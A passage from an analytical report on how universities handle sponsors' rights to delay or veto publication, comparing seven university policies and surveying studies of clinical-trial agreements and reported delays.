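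If private use exceeded the limit, the interest could become taxable. The university would then have to compensate its bondholders or lose credibility in the bond market. But a single small contract is unlikely to use up the allowance. According to a university association's 2007 brochure, reproduced in the 2021 material, no case had yet established how the provision would apply. The brochure also recorded a complaint from companies that universities raise the bond rules even for buildings with no tax-exempt debt. The complaint is fair where that is true, but refinancing may leave a university with very little such space.

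### Thesis deadlines

A delay can harm a doctoral student even when it doesn't harm a professor. The professor can work on another paper while the sponsor's lawyers prepare a patent application, but the student may need the thesis to graduate, start a job or keep a visa.

Suppose a student in the battery group must submit a thesis on Friday 14 May 2027. If the Ohio template applies and the company uses the full 90 days, it must receive the text by 12 February. The student may not have written the last chapter by then. An objection about the coating could delay the whole thesis.

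The student can reduce the problem by sending the chapter on the coating first, so that the company can file for a patent while the student writes the rest. The university may be able to examine the thesis in confidence and release it later. A clause that ends the delay on the day of filing also helps. None of these steps helps if the company has a veto and refuses to let the student use the results at all.

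### Whether these rules forbid a veto

Federal law does not prohibit a university from accepting a sponsor's veto over publication. The Ohio Attorney General therefore overstates the federal requirement in describing the state universities' position on publication as mandated by federal law as well as by their mission. A university could accept a veto, give up the export exemption for that project and follow the same controls that companies follow in their own laboratories. It could also pay any tax due and keep such contracts within the limits on its bonds. For some projects, the burden would be heavy.

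The harm a veto can do also depends on the subject. A veto over an aerospace project could keep foreign students away from important results. In a study of how shoppers read food labels, a veto would probably cause no problems under the export rules, because the study is unlikely to produce controlled technology. A university that refuses both vetoes therefore has to justify the second refusal mainly by its commitment to open research and to its students.

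The reasons for a short delay differ outside the United States. The patent argument is stronger in Europe, which has no general grace period, and students everywhere have deadlines. But the fundamental research exemption and the IRS rulings are part of American law. A British or German university has to consult its own country's export, charity and tax rules, although American export controls can still apply to American technology abroad.

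DESCA's patent delay is nevertheless about as long as the American ones. This suggests that the length depends mostly on how long it takes to file for a patent, and that the American rules mainly add penalties for longer delays.

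## University policies that refuse restrictive terms

Federal law does not forbid a sponsor's veto over publication, so a university that refuses one usually relies on its own policy. Seven policies, six American and one Canadian, differ most in what happens when a sponsor insists. Harvard, Stanford and Toronto have no provision for a permanent veto. Rochester, Oregon, Indiana and Colorado Boulder refuse one as a rule, but someone at the university can make an exception.

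### What the seven universities refuse

Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) sets the shortest time limit. A sponsor may see a manuscript up to 30 days before submission or publication, with another 30 days when necessary. It can comment and look for its own secrets or patentable material, but it cannot make or demand changes unilaterally. The only exceptions the policy allows are limited extensions of the time limits, which the provost's office may approve.

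Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) bans research that requires secrecy, including any project where the university can reasonably expect a sponsor to restrict publication for more than 90 days. The Vice Provost and Dean of Research may approve a longer delay, but the request should show that the investigator can publish within a defined period whatever else happens. Stanford may agree to even a 90-day delay only if it has no reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes. It could therefore have to refuse an ordinary 90-day clause from a company known for blocking papers.

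The University of Toronto's *Publication Policy* (2007) limits publication delays for patenting to 90 days normally and six months at most. A vice-president may authorise exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, provided they do not lead to censorship of research results. For studies on people, Toronto also refuses any contract that would stop researchers from disclosing results to participants, ethics boards or regulators when the participants' health depends on it.

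The University of Rochester's *Open Research and Free Dissemination of Ideas and Information* (2007) rules out any "fundamental limitation" on the freedom to publish, meaning any restriction except a temporary one to protect patents or prevent the inadvertent disclosure of proprietary information. The policy sets no maximum length for a temporary restriction, so a sponsor could argue that an 18-month patent delay qualifies.

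The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (2012) allows a sponsor 60 days to comment and check for proprietary data, and 90 days to screen for patents, but caps the total at 90 days so that the sponsor cannot use one period after the other. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Academic Affairs Policy on Openness in Research* allows 90 days for review followed by another 90 for patents, if the university agrees.

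Indiana University's *Research Funding Imposing Restrictions on Publication* (2013) bars the university from accepting research funding that makes publication conditional on the funder's approval. The policy sets no limit on delay and does not define approval. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* specifies in a footnote that comments, a short delay of typically no more than 90 days, and requests to remove the sponsor's confidential information do not count as approval.

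| University | Current text | Longest ordinary delay | Approval right | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | November 2011 | 60 days; generally 18 months for multi-site studies | Refused | Provost's office, for longer time limits only |
| Stanford University | April 2016 | 90 days; 24 months for multi-site clinical research | Refused | Vice Provost and Dean of Research, for longer delays with an end date |
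| University of Toronto | May 2007 | Normally 90 days, never over six months | Refused | Vice-president for research, if no censorship results |
| University of Rochester | April 2007 | "Temporary", with no number of days | Refused without an exception | President |
| University of Oregon | March 2022 | 90 days in total | Refused without an exception | Vice president for research; the research office for listed classes |
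| Indiana University | June 2025 | No limit stated | Refused without an exemption or exception | Dean of the school |
| University of Colorado Boulder | Policy undated; procedure from December 2023 | 180 days | Refused without an exception | Department chair or representative; chancellor for classified work |

Several of these texts are old but still in use. Stanford University's *Recent Policy Updates* lists no change to the openness policy between September 2025 and September 2026, and the University of Rochester still lists its policy for researchers. Indiana's 2025 update changed only the responsible administrator and the policy number.

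The University of Colorado Boulder's written policy still leaves decisions on restricted projects to the chancellor or a delegate, after a faculty committee reviews them. According to the university's *Restricted, Proprietary and Classified Research*, the committee has since changed the procedure, with the chancellor's approval, so that researchers ask their department chair or another designated representative.

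### One contract at Colorado Boulder

Suppose the battery company's draft contract requires its written consent before publication, and the research group works at the University of Colorado Boulder. A contract officer first tries to have the clause removed. If the company refuses and the professor still wants the money, the professor fills in the university's *Request to Perform Restricted and/or Proprietary Research*. The form asks for a summary of the project and a description of the restriction and its duration. The professor must also justify the request and explain how the project will protect students, postdocs and faculty without tenure.

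An appendix covers these people individually. For the group's doctoral student, it would record her role, the likely effect of the veto on her career, what she may discuss or put in her thesis, and what happens when she leaves the project. She, her adviser, the professor and the chair sign it. The chair keeps a copy of the request and reviews it from time to time. The professor sends the request to the contracts office at the proposal stage, which may be awkward because a company might not ask for a veto until it sends its draft contract.

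The student's signature shows she knew about the veto, but she may have found it hard to object if the professor also supervises her thesis. Boulder's policy protects her better than the signature does, because no thesis should rest only on a restricted project or include restricted information, and a contingency plan must let her publish in good time or finish her degree some other way. The professor also has a reason to hesitate, because Boulder ignores unpublishable results in promotion decisions until the sponsor releases them.

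Letting the chair decide is probably faster, but the chair works with the applicant every day, and the department may benefit from the grant. The faculty committee, which has less at stake, now reviews only unusual cases.

The same contract would face different obstacles at other universities. Staff at Stanford use the university's *Openness in Research Checklist* and refer a contract to an associate vice provost if it includes a right to review a paper for anything besides patents and proprietary information. At Indiana, a dean would have to overcome a presumption against restrictions that benefit one company commercially and have no public value. At Oregon, a committee made up mostly of faculty would consider whether the research would substantially benefit the public despite the veto, then advise the vice president for research, who makes the decision.

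Few of these decisions leave a public record. Harvard's sponsored programs office keeps a record of exceptions and reports to the provost every year, so the provost can see whether they are becoming routine. At Indiana, a dean must approve a written plan that describes the restrictions, the costs and the protection of people's careers, and must notify the research administration office. Rochester's president decides whether to inform the faculty senate or the trustees. Boulder's policy makes each petition an open document, but none of the seven policies requires the university to publish how many exceptions it grants, so an outsider cannot tell from the policy how often the university refuses.

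### Services, secrets and national security

Universities commonly exempt services such as routine testing from these policies. Boulder's policy excludes technical measurement and evaluation that does "not normally lead to publishable information". Indiana exempts anything that is not a systematic study intended to create new knowledge. Both universities must classify work before they know the results, so an important finding from a routine test could fall outside the publication policy.

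Boulder's policy also does not cover personal consulting outside university facilities. The same professor could therefore test the additive in the company's laboratory without asking the chair, under a contract that lets the company veto publication.

Indiana's broadest exemption covers research that the university reasonably expects to serve the public good rather than the private benefit of a single sponsor. The policy's example is government research whose data should appear in a public database or in policy documents. Under this wording, a state agency could be given a veto over a study of its own programme without a dean's approval. This is a weakness because agencies, like companies, can dislike a study's findings.

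When a project needs an exception, Indiana looks more favourably on restrictions for national security than on those that give a business a commercial advantage. Boulder lets only the chancellor approve classified research, prefers it to take place off campus and makes the sponsor pay for security.

Stanford allows an investigator to use information under national security controls only if it is peripheral to the project. Colleagues without access to it must be able to take part fully in all intellectually significant work, and the university must expect to publish the results without unusual restrictions. The policy came up in 2007, when 60 faculty members signed a letter of concern about a $105 million Army computing programme. According to Stanford Magazine's *No Conflict Found in Army Agreement* (2008), a faculty senate committee concluded in 2008 that Stanford's participation did not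 conflict with the policy.

Most of these universities accept proprietary information from a sponsor if they can publish the results without it. Oregon requires the sponsor to label such information before handing it over. Stanford makes the source identify the sentences in a paper that would disclose its secrets, which prevents a company from objecting to a whole chapter. Stanford also treats a project as secret if confidential data are so central that a team member without access to them could not participate fully. The battery additive's formula would be a borderline case, because a student who didn't know it could measure the loss of capacity but might be unable to work out the cause.

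### Why Oregon revised its policy

In 2021, the University of Oregon's research office proposed exceptions to its existing policy because it thought the policy was itself restricting academic freedom. According to the university's *Policy Concepts*, the policy didn't account for the rights of indigenous peoples to control their natural resources and languages, which prevented researchers from working with tribes. It also didn't allow for the publication schedules of national research consortia, or for patent delays of more than 90 days. Providers of standardised tests had a problem with it too, because publishing the questions can ruin a test.

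A joint committee of faculty and administrators revised the draft. The university senate approved it in December 2021 and the president in March 2022. The new policy has a streamlined procedure for five classes of restriction:

- control over a people's cultural resources or property;
- publication control in projects run by academic, government or non-profit organisations with a clear mission to publish;
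- participation in standards bodies that industry does not control;
- protection of research participants, personal information or endangered species;
- confidentiality of standardised tests.

Everyone who works on such a project must agree to the restriction in writing. None of the five classes covers a company that just wants to keep an unwelcome result quiet. A tribe's control over publication could also hide an unwelcome finding, but it usually protects knowledge that belonged to the tribe before the research began. This makes it more like the battery company's claim to its formula than a claim to the group's measurements.

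The patent exception is looser. Oregon may now agree to delay publication for more than 90 days if the lead researcher consents, the patent filing requires the time, the research office approves, and the delay is unlikely to hold up a student's graduation. The delay must be "reasonable", but the policy sets no maximum, so a sponsor with a complicated invention could ask for a year.

In another respect, the revision made the policy stricter. It previously prohibited "fundamental and inherent" limits on publication, a phrase much like Rochester's, but now prohibits any limit beyond the standard delays unless an exception applies. A researcher who wants to accept an unusual clause must now make a written request and can no longer argue that the restriction isn't fundamental.

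### The University of California's 2004 report

Faculty at the University of California had considered the same problem earlier and were more wary of exceptions. In 2003, leaders of the Academic Senate, the university's faculty governing body, asked a committee to examine restrictions in contracts, grants and gifts. The Senate's *Report on Problematic Restrictive Clauses in Contracts, Grants and Gifts for Research* (2004) drew on information from research administrators, fundraising staff and faculty across the campuses.

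The committee found the university's policies basically sound and thought administrators were applying them carefully. The only new kinds of problematic restriction it found becoming common were related to national security and tobacco funding. After the September 2001 attacks, federal contracts increasingly included reviews of papers for "sensitive but unclassified" information and bans on foreign researchers. Companies with federal contracts sometimes passed these terms on to the university in subcontracts.

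Companies were also bargaining harder, mostly over matters other than publication. They wanted ownership of inventions, exclusive or royalty-free licences, limits on their liability, and promises that a researcher would not take money from others for similar work. Staff at one campus noticed that when the economy was weak, companies pushed harder for terms that reduced their financial risk.

Some of the university's campuses enforced the policy even when it lost them money. One declined two corporate awards worth nearly $500,000 together after two months of negotiation failed to remove restrictions on publication and citizenship. Another failed to persuade a federal agency to drop its right to approve papers. But the committee did not read a sample of signed contracts, so it could not say how many restrictive clauses campuses had accepted.

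The committee also faced the argument, later made by Oregon's research office, that refusing a clause can also limit a researcher's freedom. A professor may be willing to accept a veto to do a study that would otherwise be impossible. The university's rule barred approval clauses even then, and the committee defended the rule as protecting the public and the faculty as a whole. This defense is more convincing than an appeal to the professor's own freedom, because a company that gets a veto from one professor can ask the next for the same. Students on the project may also not have agreed to the veto.

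The committee therefore recommended against routine exceptions, apart from cases such as classified research where the president finds an exception necessary to protect the public interest. It recommended instead that faculty have a clear way to appeal when administrators reject a contract's wording. The committee also wanted administrators to tell the Senate about new types of restriction and consult it on whether to accept them. It asked for a guide explaining the contract rules to researchers, and for fundraising staff to apply the same principles to gifts.

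The committee objected to restrictive terms rather than to unpopular sponsors. Some faculty groups had voted to refuse tobacco money, and it opposed these bans because they stopped colleagues from accepting grants that otherwise complied with university policy.

Oregon's later list of exceptions is less contradictory than it seems. Four of its five classes cover particular kinds of information or organisation that a university can describe in advance. The fifth covers projects run by bodies with a mission to publish, so it poses little risk of suppression. The committee's warning applies better to Oregon's open-ended process for other requests, or to Boulder's form.

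### When the company offers data

A university that refuses restrictions on publication can lose research even when no money is involved. In *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021), the Stanford economist Alvin Roth writes that several organisations interested in sharing data with him sent him data use agreements in the first months of that year. He declined more than once because the agreements restricted publication in ways that conflicted with Stanford's policy and, he thought, with those of most other universities.

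Roth gives two reasons for such policies: academic freedom and the risk of selection bias in published findings. As an example of selection bias, suppose ten teams study a delivery company's data, and five find that its scheduling system lowers drivers' pay while five find no effect. If the company blocks the unfavourable papers, readers see only the five that found no effect, and are misled even if each of those papers is sound.

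Roth quotes the part of Stanford's policy that covers publication delays in sponsored research. Another part is even more relevant to data, because it applies whenever an outsider gives an investigator confidential information, whether or not payment is involved. The outsider may check a paper for that information, but must do so quickly and may not try to block publication for any other reason.

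Other policies cover free data less clearly. The University of Toronto's *Publication Policy* page for researchers lists data transfer and non-disclosure agreements among the contracts that the university prepares to comply with the policy. Indiana's policy applies to "all funded research" and bars certain research funding, so a company that supplies only data could argue that the policy doesn't apply. A company that provides free access to an AI model could make the same argument, which a later section examines.

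Roth also quotes *Waiting for data*, a 2020 article in *Science* by Michelle Mello and other Stanford researchers about negotiations over data use agreements. University negotiators told them that disputes about publication rights and ownership of researchers' work were less common than those about privacy or liability, but serious when they occurred. The article advises universities to be more flexible about liability for low-risk data and to stand firm on publication. It also recommends a standard agreement for all universities, which would show companies that they cannot get a veto by going to another campus.

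### The Canadian teachers' criticism

The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), which represents academic staff, began a campaign at the end of 2004 against university policies that it thought gave researchers very little protection. In *Freedom to Publish Campaign Launched*, CAUT's executive director, James Turk, said that most universities supported the freedom to publish in their policies but let funders restrict publication for long periods. CAUT also blamed universities' technology transfer offices for pressing researchers to delay or abandon papers for the sake of patents. In a related column, it described some policies as "full of sentimental rhetoric" and argued that 60 days was enough to file a patent.

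The criticism of Toronto's policy was fair at the time. A marked-up draft of the University of Toronto's *Publication Policy* (2007) shows the 1975 rules it replaced. Under those rules, a sponsor could hold back results for 12 months after the final report, even if it only wanted to publish first, and for up to 24 months in exceptional cases.

The University of Toronto's *Report Number 129 of the Committee on Academic Policy and Programs* (2007) describes the shorter limit and the protection for people in studies as the two key changes. The campaign may have had some influence, but a memorandum from the University of Toronto (2007) says the aim was to bring the policy into line with those of the medical faculty and the teaching hospitals.

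Some universities still allow long publication delays. The University of Calgary allows up to six months for intellectual property filings. In the United States, Syracuse University's *3.45 Classified or Proprietary Research* prohibits only restrictions longer than 36 months, so a permitted restriction could last for much of a doctorate.

The 60-day limit is harder to defend as a test of a good policy. Of the seven universities in the table, only Harvard would pass. CAUT gives no evidence that 60 days is enough time to file a patent application and 90 days is too long. This objection does not extend to a delay of three years.

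For *Open for Business* (2013), CAUT identified about 20 collaborations between Canadian universities and companies, donors or governments. Most of the universities refused to hand over the agreements, so CAUT had to request them under access-to-information laws. It eventually obtained enough material to assess 12 agreements. Five protected the right to publish, apart from a delay of up to 60 days for patenting. Five did not, and two were too unclear to judge.

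A contract with a 90-day patent delay would also fail CAUT's standard, so these figures don't show that five universities accepted vetoes. The sample was small and depended on which documents CAUT could get, and five of the 12 agreements concerned teaching programmes or schools rather than research collaborations. Only two of the agreements were public when the universities approved them. This secrecy is clearer evidence of a problem, because it meant most professors could not have checked the terms against their university's policy.

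Calgary's vice-president for research, Ed McCauley, told the student newspaper The Charlatan that the university's code of conduct protected academic freedom and applied to every agreement, so individual contracts did not need their own clause. Turk replied that the protection had to be in the contract. McGill's contracts official, Nathan Currier, said in The McGill Tribune's *Delving deeper* that the university insists that researchers and students can always use the intellectual property for academic and research purposes. But a right to use an invention does not necessarily include a right to publish the results.

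McCauley's argument works if the contracts office applies the policy before it signs. After that, the company can rely on the contract, and a code of conduct it never accepted will not usually change the contract's terms. CAUT's main remedy in 2004, putting the right to publish into collective agreements with academic staff, has the same limitation. Such an agreement could give a professor a complaint against the university, but the company could still try to enforce its veto.

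## How often the norm is broken

Nobody has measured how often sponsors stop university researchers from publishing. Researchers have instead asked administrators which terms they would accept, examined contracts and trial plans, and asked scientists whether they have delayed a paper. Nearly all American medical schools in one survey said they would refuse a sponsor's veto, but trial documents from Europe and Canada usually gave the company some say over publication. In about a third of one Danish sample, investigators had to comply with the company's comments on their papers. Reports of sponsors using such powers are much rarer, though the surveys would miss many cases.

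Most of this evidence is old. The newest review of trial documents covers trials approved in 2012 and 2013, and the best survey of delayed papers dates from 2006. Most of the evidence also concerns medicine, and very little concerns computer science.

### What administrators say they would accept

In 2004, Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert asked administrators at American medical schools which clauses their offices would approve in a contract for a company-sponsored clinical trial. Of the 122 schools they approached, 107 took part. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005) reports that 93% would refuse to let the sponsor decide whether the results were published.

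The schools agreed much less about other powers. Half would let the company write the article, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. Twenty-four percent would let it insert its own statistical analysis, 47% would not, and the rest were unsure. Forty-one percent would accept a clause that stopped investigators from sharing data with others after the trial, and 34% would refuse it. A company that writes the paper and chooses the analysis may not need a veto, because it can soften an unwelcome result before anyone submits the paper.

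The researchers could not examine any contracts, so the 93% figure is based on what officials said about their own offices. Officials who know their university's policy have a reason to say their office follows it. The researchers also counted each school once, whether it signed five trial contracts a year or several hundred.

Professors were more willing than administrators to make concessions to sponsors. Mello, Studdert and Clarridge put similar questions to 884 medical school faculty active in clinical research. A relatively large proportion of those who ran trials would accept clauses giving the sponsor considerable control over how the results were released, and on several points they disagreed with the administrators who negotiated for them. This supports having contracts negotiated by an office that isn't trying to publish the research itself. It also means that a survey of administrators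 is weak evidence about agreements that professors make without them.

### What officials reported about signed contracts

Two years earlier, between November 2001 and January 2002, Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University had interviewed officials at 108 of the same 122 medical schools about the contracts they had signed for trials run at several hospitals. The median school had signed 103 such contracts in the previous year.

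Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* reports how the contracts compared with guidelines from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members had grown worried about company control of trials. At the median school, only 1% of contracts required that a joint paper's authors have access to all the trial's data. 40% specified who controlled the editing of that paper, and less than 1% guaranteed that the results would be published.

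That last figure shows how few schools had protected themselves against a sponsor that never produced the joint paper. It does not mean that sponsors could veto publication in the other 99% of contracts. A contract that gives each hospital the right to publish after a reasonable wait for the joint paper meets the academic baseline, even if it doesn't guarantee that anyone will write the joint paper.

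The limits on access to data are more worrying. Most contracts gave a hospital access to the data from its own patients, but these might be too few for a paper worth publishing, even if its researchers were free to publish. Schools that coordinated a whole trial did better, with full access in 50% of contracts.

Timing explains some of the low scores. The editors issued the revised guidelines in autumn 2001, only weeks before the interviews began, so the schools had probably signed most of the contracts before they saw the guidelines. The schools also differed widely. A quarter of them reported full data access in at least 21% of their contracts, against a median of 1%. The scores are estimates that officials gave in interviews, and the researchers did not check them against a sample of contracts.

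Schulman explained the results by saying that the institutions had told his team they felt "almost powerless in these contracts" (quoted in KFF Health News, *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies*). One hospital among 50 in a trial has little leverage because the company can recruit patients elsewhere.

### What trial plans contain

Several European teams read documents instead of asking officials. They mostly used protocols, the plans that researchers must submit to an ethics committee before a trial begins. Protocols often include a paragraph about publication, and they are easier to collect than contracts because ethics committees keep copies.

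*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 protocols for company-initiated trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints, for a total of 40 (91%). In a second set of 44 protocols, from 2004, 41 contained constraints.

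Half is an upper limit on the vetoes in that group of 22, though it is often taken as the share of trials in which the company could have blocked publication. A company can own the data without controlling publication, as in the University of Rochester's trial template. All the older trials had also led to a published paper, because the researchers wanted to compare each protocol with its article. The sample therefore excluded any trial that a sponsor had suppressed completely.

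None of those articles mentioned the constraints, so a doctor reading one could not tell that the company had a say in whether it was published.

Ten years later, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues published a much larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016). They had full access to the files of six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, and found 647 protocols from 2000 to 2003 for trials with some company involvement, even if the company only supplied the drug. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could "disapprove or at least review" a manuscript.

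The words "or at least" make the 86% figure almost useless as a measure of vetoes. The researchers had planned to count approval rights and review rights separately, but the protocols were worded so ambiguously that they merged the two. The figure would therefore include a contract that gave the battery company from earlier sections 30 days to check a paper for its formula, as well as one that let the company block the paper. The ambiguity is also a problem for researchers working under these contracts, who may know no better than the study's coders what they have agreed to.

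Another 191 protocols did not mention publication, so the 393 are 61% of the whole sample. Some of those 191 trials may have had restrictions in a separate contract that the researchers never saw.

Companies' rights over publication depended heavily on who sponsored the trial. Where the company was the formal sponsor, 92% of protocols that mentioned an agreement gave it a right to disapprove or review publication. Where an academic investigator was the sponsor and the company only helped, the figure was 26%. One would expect this difference if the side that drafts the protocol also writes the publication paragraph.

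Kasenda and colleagues also looked at 268 published trials whose protocol set out an agreement, and found that the articles for 197 of them (74%) did not mention it. In 25 articles, the authors implied that they had been free of constraints, but 18 of the 25 protocols contained a constraint. Journal disclosures are therefore a poor way to count restrictions.

The newest study is smaller but separates the companies' different powers. In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain protocols, publication agreements and other documents for 42 trials that Danish committees approved between October 2012 and March 2013. Companies constrained publication in 30 trials (71%), including 29 of the 32 (91%) in which a company was the main or only sponsor. Gøtzsche's team had found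 the same 91% share for 1994 and 1995.

In those 30 trials, the sponsor's powers were as follows. One trial could have several of them.

| Power over publication | Trials, out of 42 | How it compares with the academic baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Review a paper or talk in advance | 30 (71%) | Acceptable with a time limit |
| Bar publication for a set period | 22 (52%) | Acceptable while waiting for a joint paper, with a deadline |
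| Delay publication | 21 (50%) | Acceptable for a patent, with a deadline |
| Comment, with no duty on investigators to comply | 14 (33%) | Acceptable |
| Comment, with a duty on investigators to comply | 13 (31%) | Fails if it covers more than the sponsor's secrets |

The 13 trials in which investigators had to comply with the company's comments are the closest any of these studies comes to a count of approval rights. A company that can demand any change can remove a finding it dislikes and let the rest of the paper appear. Some of the 13 clauses may have been narrower, but others cannot check this because the researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents and so could not publish the wording.

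The 31% is also imprecise because it is based on only 42 trials. Even if the sample was representative, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 46%. The sample may not have been representative, because the researchers had to exclude the 794 of the 1,401 trials on the national list that they could not find in any trial registry.

Many of the other constraints were probably legitimate. Of the 42 trials, 39 involved more than one centre, where there is a strong case for waiting for a joint paper. The 71% figure is therefore a much better measure of how often companies have some say over publication than of how often they break the norm.

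### Contracts outside drug research

For other subjects, the evidence is mostly small collections of contracts that campaigners obtained. The main exception is a survey from the early 1990s, reported in *University–Industry Research Centers in the United States* (1994). Wesley Cohen, Richard Florida and Richard Goe surveyed the heads of campus centres that did joint research with companies. More than half of the centres let companies delay publication, and about a third let them have information deleted from a paper.

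A right of deletion breaks the academic norm only if it covers the university's own findings. The centres could have been describing that, or only the ordinary removal of a sponsor's confidential information. The survey is also more than 30 years old, and many universities have written or revised their publication policies since then.

For *Big Oil Goes to College* (2010), Washburn collected ten agreements between energy companies and American universities, worth $833 million in company funding over ten years, and had outside lawyers review them. Nine of the ten affirmed the university's right to publish. None limited the sponsor's delay of publication to 60 days or less, the limit she attributes to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

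As a test, 60 days is strict, and most of the templates compared earlier would fail it. Three of the contracts had more serious problems:

- An agreement for a biofuels centre at the University of Colorado Boulder and three other Colorado institutions let the sponsors delay publication for up to 210 days.
- An agreement with Chevron allowed a delay of up to a year, which also applied to student theses.
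- Stanford's agreement with ExxonMobil and three other companies gave them 60 days to consider patents and then set no maximum on further delay.

The Stanford contract set no fixed time limit on publication delays, though the university's current policy treats an expected restriction of more than 90 days as secrecy. A strict policy and a loose contract can therefore exist on the same campus, which a survey of policies would not reveal. The contract does not prove that the companies ever delayed a paper there.

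The Center for American Progress, a liberal research and advocacy group, published Washburn's study, and university representatives immediately disputed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Group challenges independence of research contracts* (2010). Washburn notes that, as far as she knew, no court had tested the clauses, and that some of the reviewers' ratings were subjective. The ten contracts were also unusual in that they covered large, long alliances with powerful companies, and most came from state universities, because public records laws do not cover private ones. A one-year contract with a small manufacturer might look quite different.

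The Canadian Association of University Teachers copied Washburn's approach in the 2013 review described earlier, and its 60-day standard creates the same difficulty. The review also found that only two of the seven research collaborations had agreements specifically ensuring that researchers could see all the data collected for their own projects. CAUT had to leave out agreements that universities had redacted too heavily to analyse. If those contained the worst terms, the review makes Canadian practice look better than it was.

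Coca-Cola's contracts show how much can depend on clauses other than the one on publication. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) analyses five research agreements. They were the only ones in the 87,013 pages that U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the food industry, obtained through 129 freedom of information requests to public bodies in five countries. Ruskin is a co-director of the group.

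Most of the terms found in Coca-Cola's research agreements were ordinary. Coca-Cola could comment on a draft, but the researchers could reject its comments unless they concerned confidential information. One agreement let the company delay a paper for up to 120 days to protect a patent or its proprietary interests. In an email, a compliance official at the University of South Carolina described one of the company's contracts as typical for industry, with "no bar on publication".

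A 2012 contract with Louisiana State University for a study of sports drinks was more restrictive. The researchers could publish before delivering their final report only if both sides approved in writing. Under the same clause, the company would not be approving the content, so it is unclear what the approval was for. The requirement ended once the company had the report. But the company could also end the study early without giving a reason, and the university then had to hand over the data and all unfinished work. A sponsor that disliked the early results could in theory have stopped the study before a final report existed.

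Steele and colleagues found no evidence in the emails that Coca-Cola had prevented publication of unfavourable research. They found one programme that the company seemed to have dropped with little explanation to the researchers, but nothing indicates that the results were the reason. Their abstract's statement that the company "can thus prevent publication of unfavourable research" is stronger than the clauses alone support. Coca-Cola told BMJ (2019) that it does not have the right to prevent publication of research it funds, which appears to be correct for completed studies under these contracts.

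The emails also recorded a negotiation over a Coca-Cola grant to the University of Toronto. The company's draft let it "approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant or the related work. The professor, John Sievenpiper, objected that this was very restrictive for a supposedly unrestricted grant, and after much discussion by email the company agreed to a duty to consult in good faith instead. A study of the signed contract alone would have missed both the original demand and the company's concession.

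### How often sponsors use their powers

A sponsor may have a veto for years and never use it, so researchers have to ask the people involved how often sponsors use their powers, and only a few have done so.

The best figures come from surveys of American life scientists by David Blumenthal and colleagues, which *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) summarises. In a 1990s survey of more than 2,000 academics, 20% had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% (about 6% of everyone surveyed) had done so to slow the spread of undesired results.

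In a 2006 follow-up survey, 5% of scientists with industry funding reported a delay of more than six months meant to limit the spread of undesired results, compared with 1% of those without it. If industry funding explains the whole difference, it accounts for about four extra cases per 100 industry-funded scientists.

Sponsor interference may not explain all of the survey's results. Scientists with company money probably work more often on products, where an undesired result has a commercial cost. The question also covered self-censorship, so some respondents may have delayed a paper without being asked, because they feared losing the next grant. The survey could also understate interference, because it would miss many papers that scientists abandoned, and scientists may not like to admit that they let a sponsor interfere.

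Standard Japanese contracts let the company restrict publication of joint research, and about half the Japanese companies that Kneller and colleagues interviewed in 2008 said they sometimes did so. One said it never did and always supported the academics' freedom to publish. The study covered 90 companies but included only 21 Japanese interviews. It asked companies to describe an important collaboration with a university, so most chose a successful one. Even so, companies have little reason to exaggerate how often they restrict publication.

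As the Japanese contracts show, the norm is strongest in North America and Britain. Even in Britain, the Lambert toolkit offers sponsors control over publication if they pay the full cost of the project. A Japanese professor whose sponsor deletes a result may regard this as a normal part of the contract and not report it as a violation.

Government agencies also interfere with research they pay for. In 2006, Bahareh Yazahmeidi and D'Arcy Holman surveyed Australian public health academics about suppression by governments. Of the 302 who replied, 21% had experienced it at least once in the previous five and a half years. Only 46% of those invited replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. If none of those who did not reply had experienced suppression, the rate would fall to about 10%. The survey does not show what companies do. It is still a reason to apply the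 same tests to contracts with public agencies as to contracts with companies, which some university policies do not do.

Publication rates offer a rough, indirect check. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 61% of trials with a right to disapprove or review were published in a journal, compared with 72% of trials whose protocol left the investigators free. Sponsors suppressing some papers would produce a difference in this direction, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size because the free group had only 39 trials. Academics had also sponsored most of the trials in that group. Across the whole sample, company-sponsored and academic-sponsored trials were published at the same rate, 60%. Many medical trials go unpublished whoever runs them, and a restrictive clause alone does not show why.

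### Why the rates differ so much

Depending on the study, the norm appears to be nearly universal or broken nine times out of ten, mainly because the studies count different things. The table sets out what each of the main figures can show about an outright veto.

| Study | Headline figure | What it shows about vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Mello, Clarridge and Studdert | 93% of medical schools would refuse a veto | At most 7% might accept one, by their own account |
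| Schulman and colleagues | Under 1% of contracts guaranteed publication | Nothing, because a contract without a guarantee need not contain a veto |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 91% of older protocols had constraints | Half let the sponsor approve the paper or own the data |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 86% of protocols with an agreement had constraints | Vetoes and plain review are in one figure |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 71% of trials had constraints | 31% required investigators to comply with comments |
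| Washburn | No contract kept to 60 days | Nine of ten affirmed the right to publish |
| CAUT | Five of 12 agreements failed to protect publication | A delay of more than 60 days also counts as a failure |

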